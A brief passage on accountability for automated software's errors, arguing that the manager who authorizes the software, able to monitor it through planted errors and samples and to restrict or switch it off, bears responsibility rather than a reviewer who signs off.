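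Even when software scores high on accuracy, someone must answer for its remaining errors. A reviewer who catches few errors can't take on that responsibility by signing. The manager who authorizes the software is better placed to do so, because they can see the results from planted errors and samples, and can restrict the software or switch it off when those results get worse.
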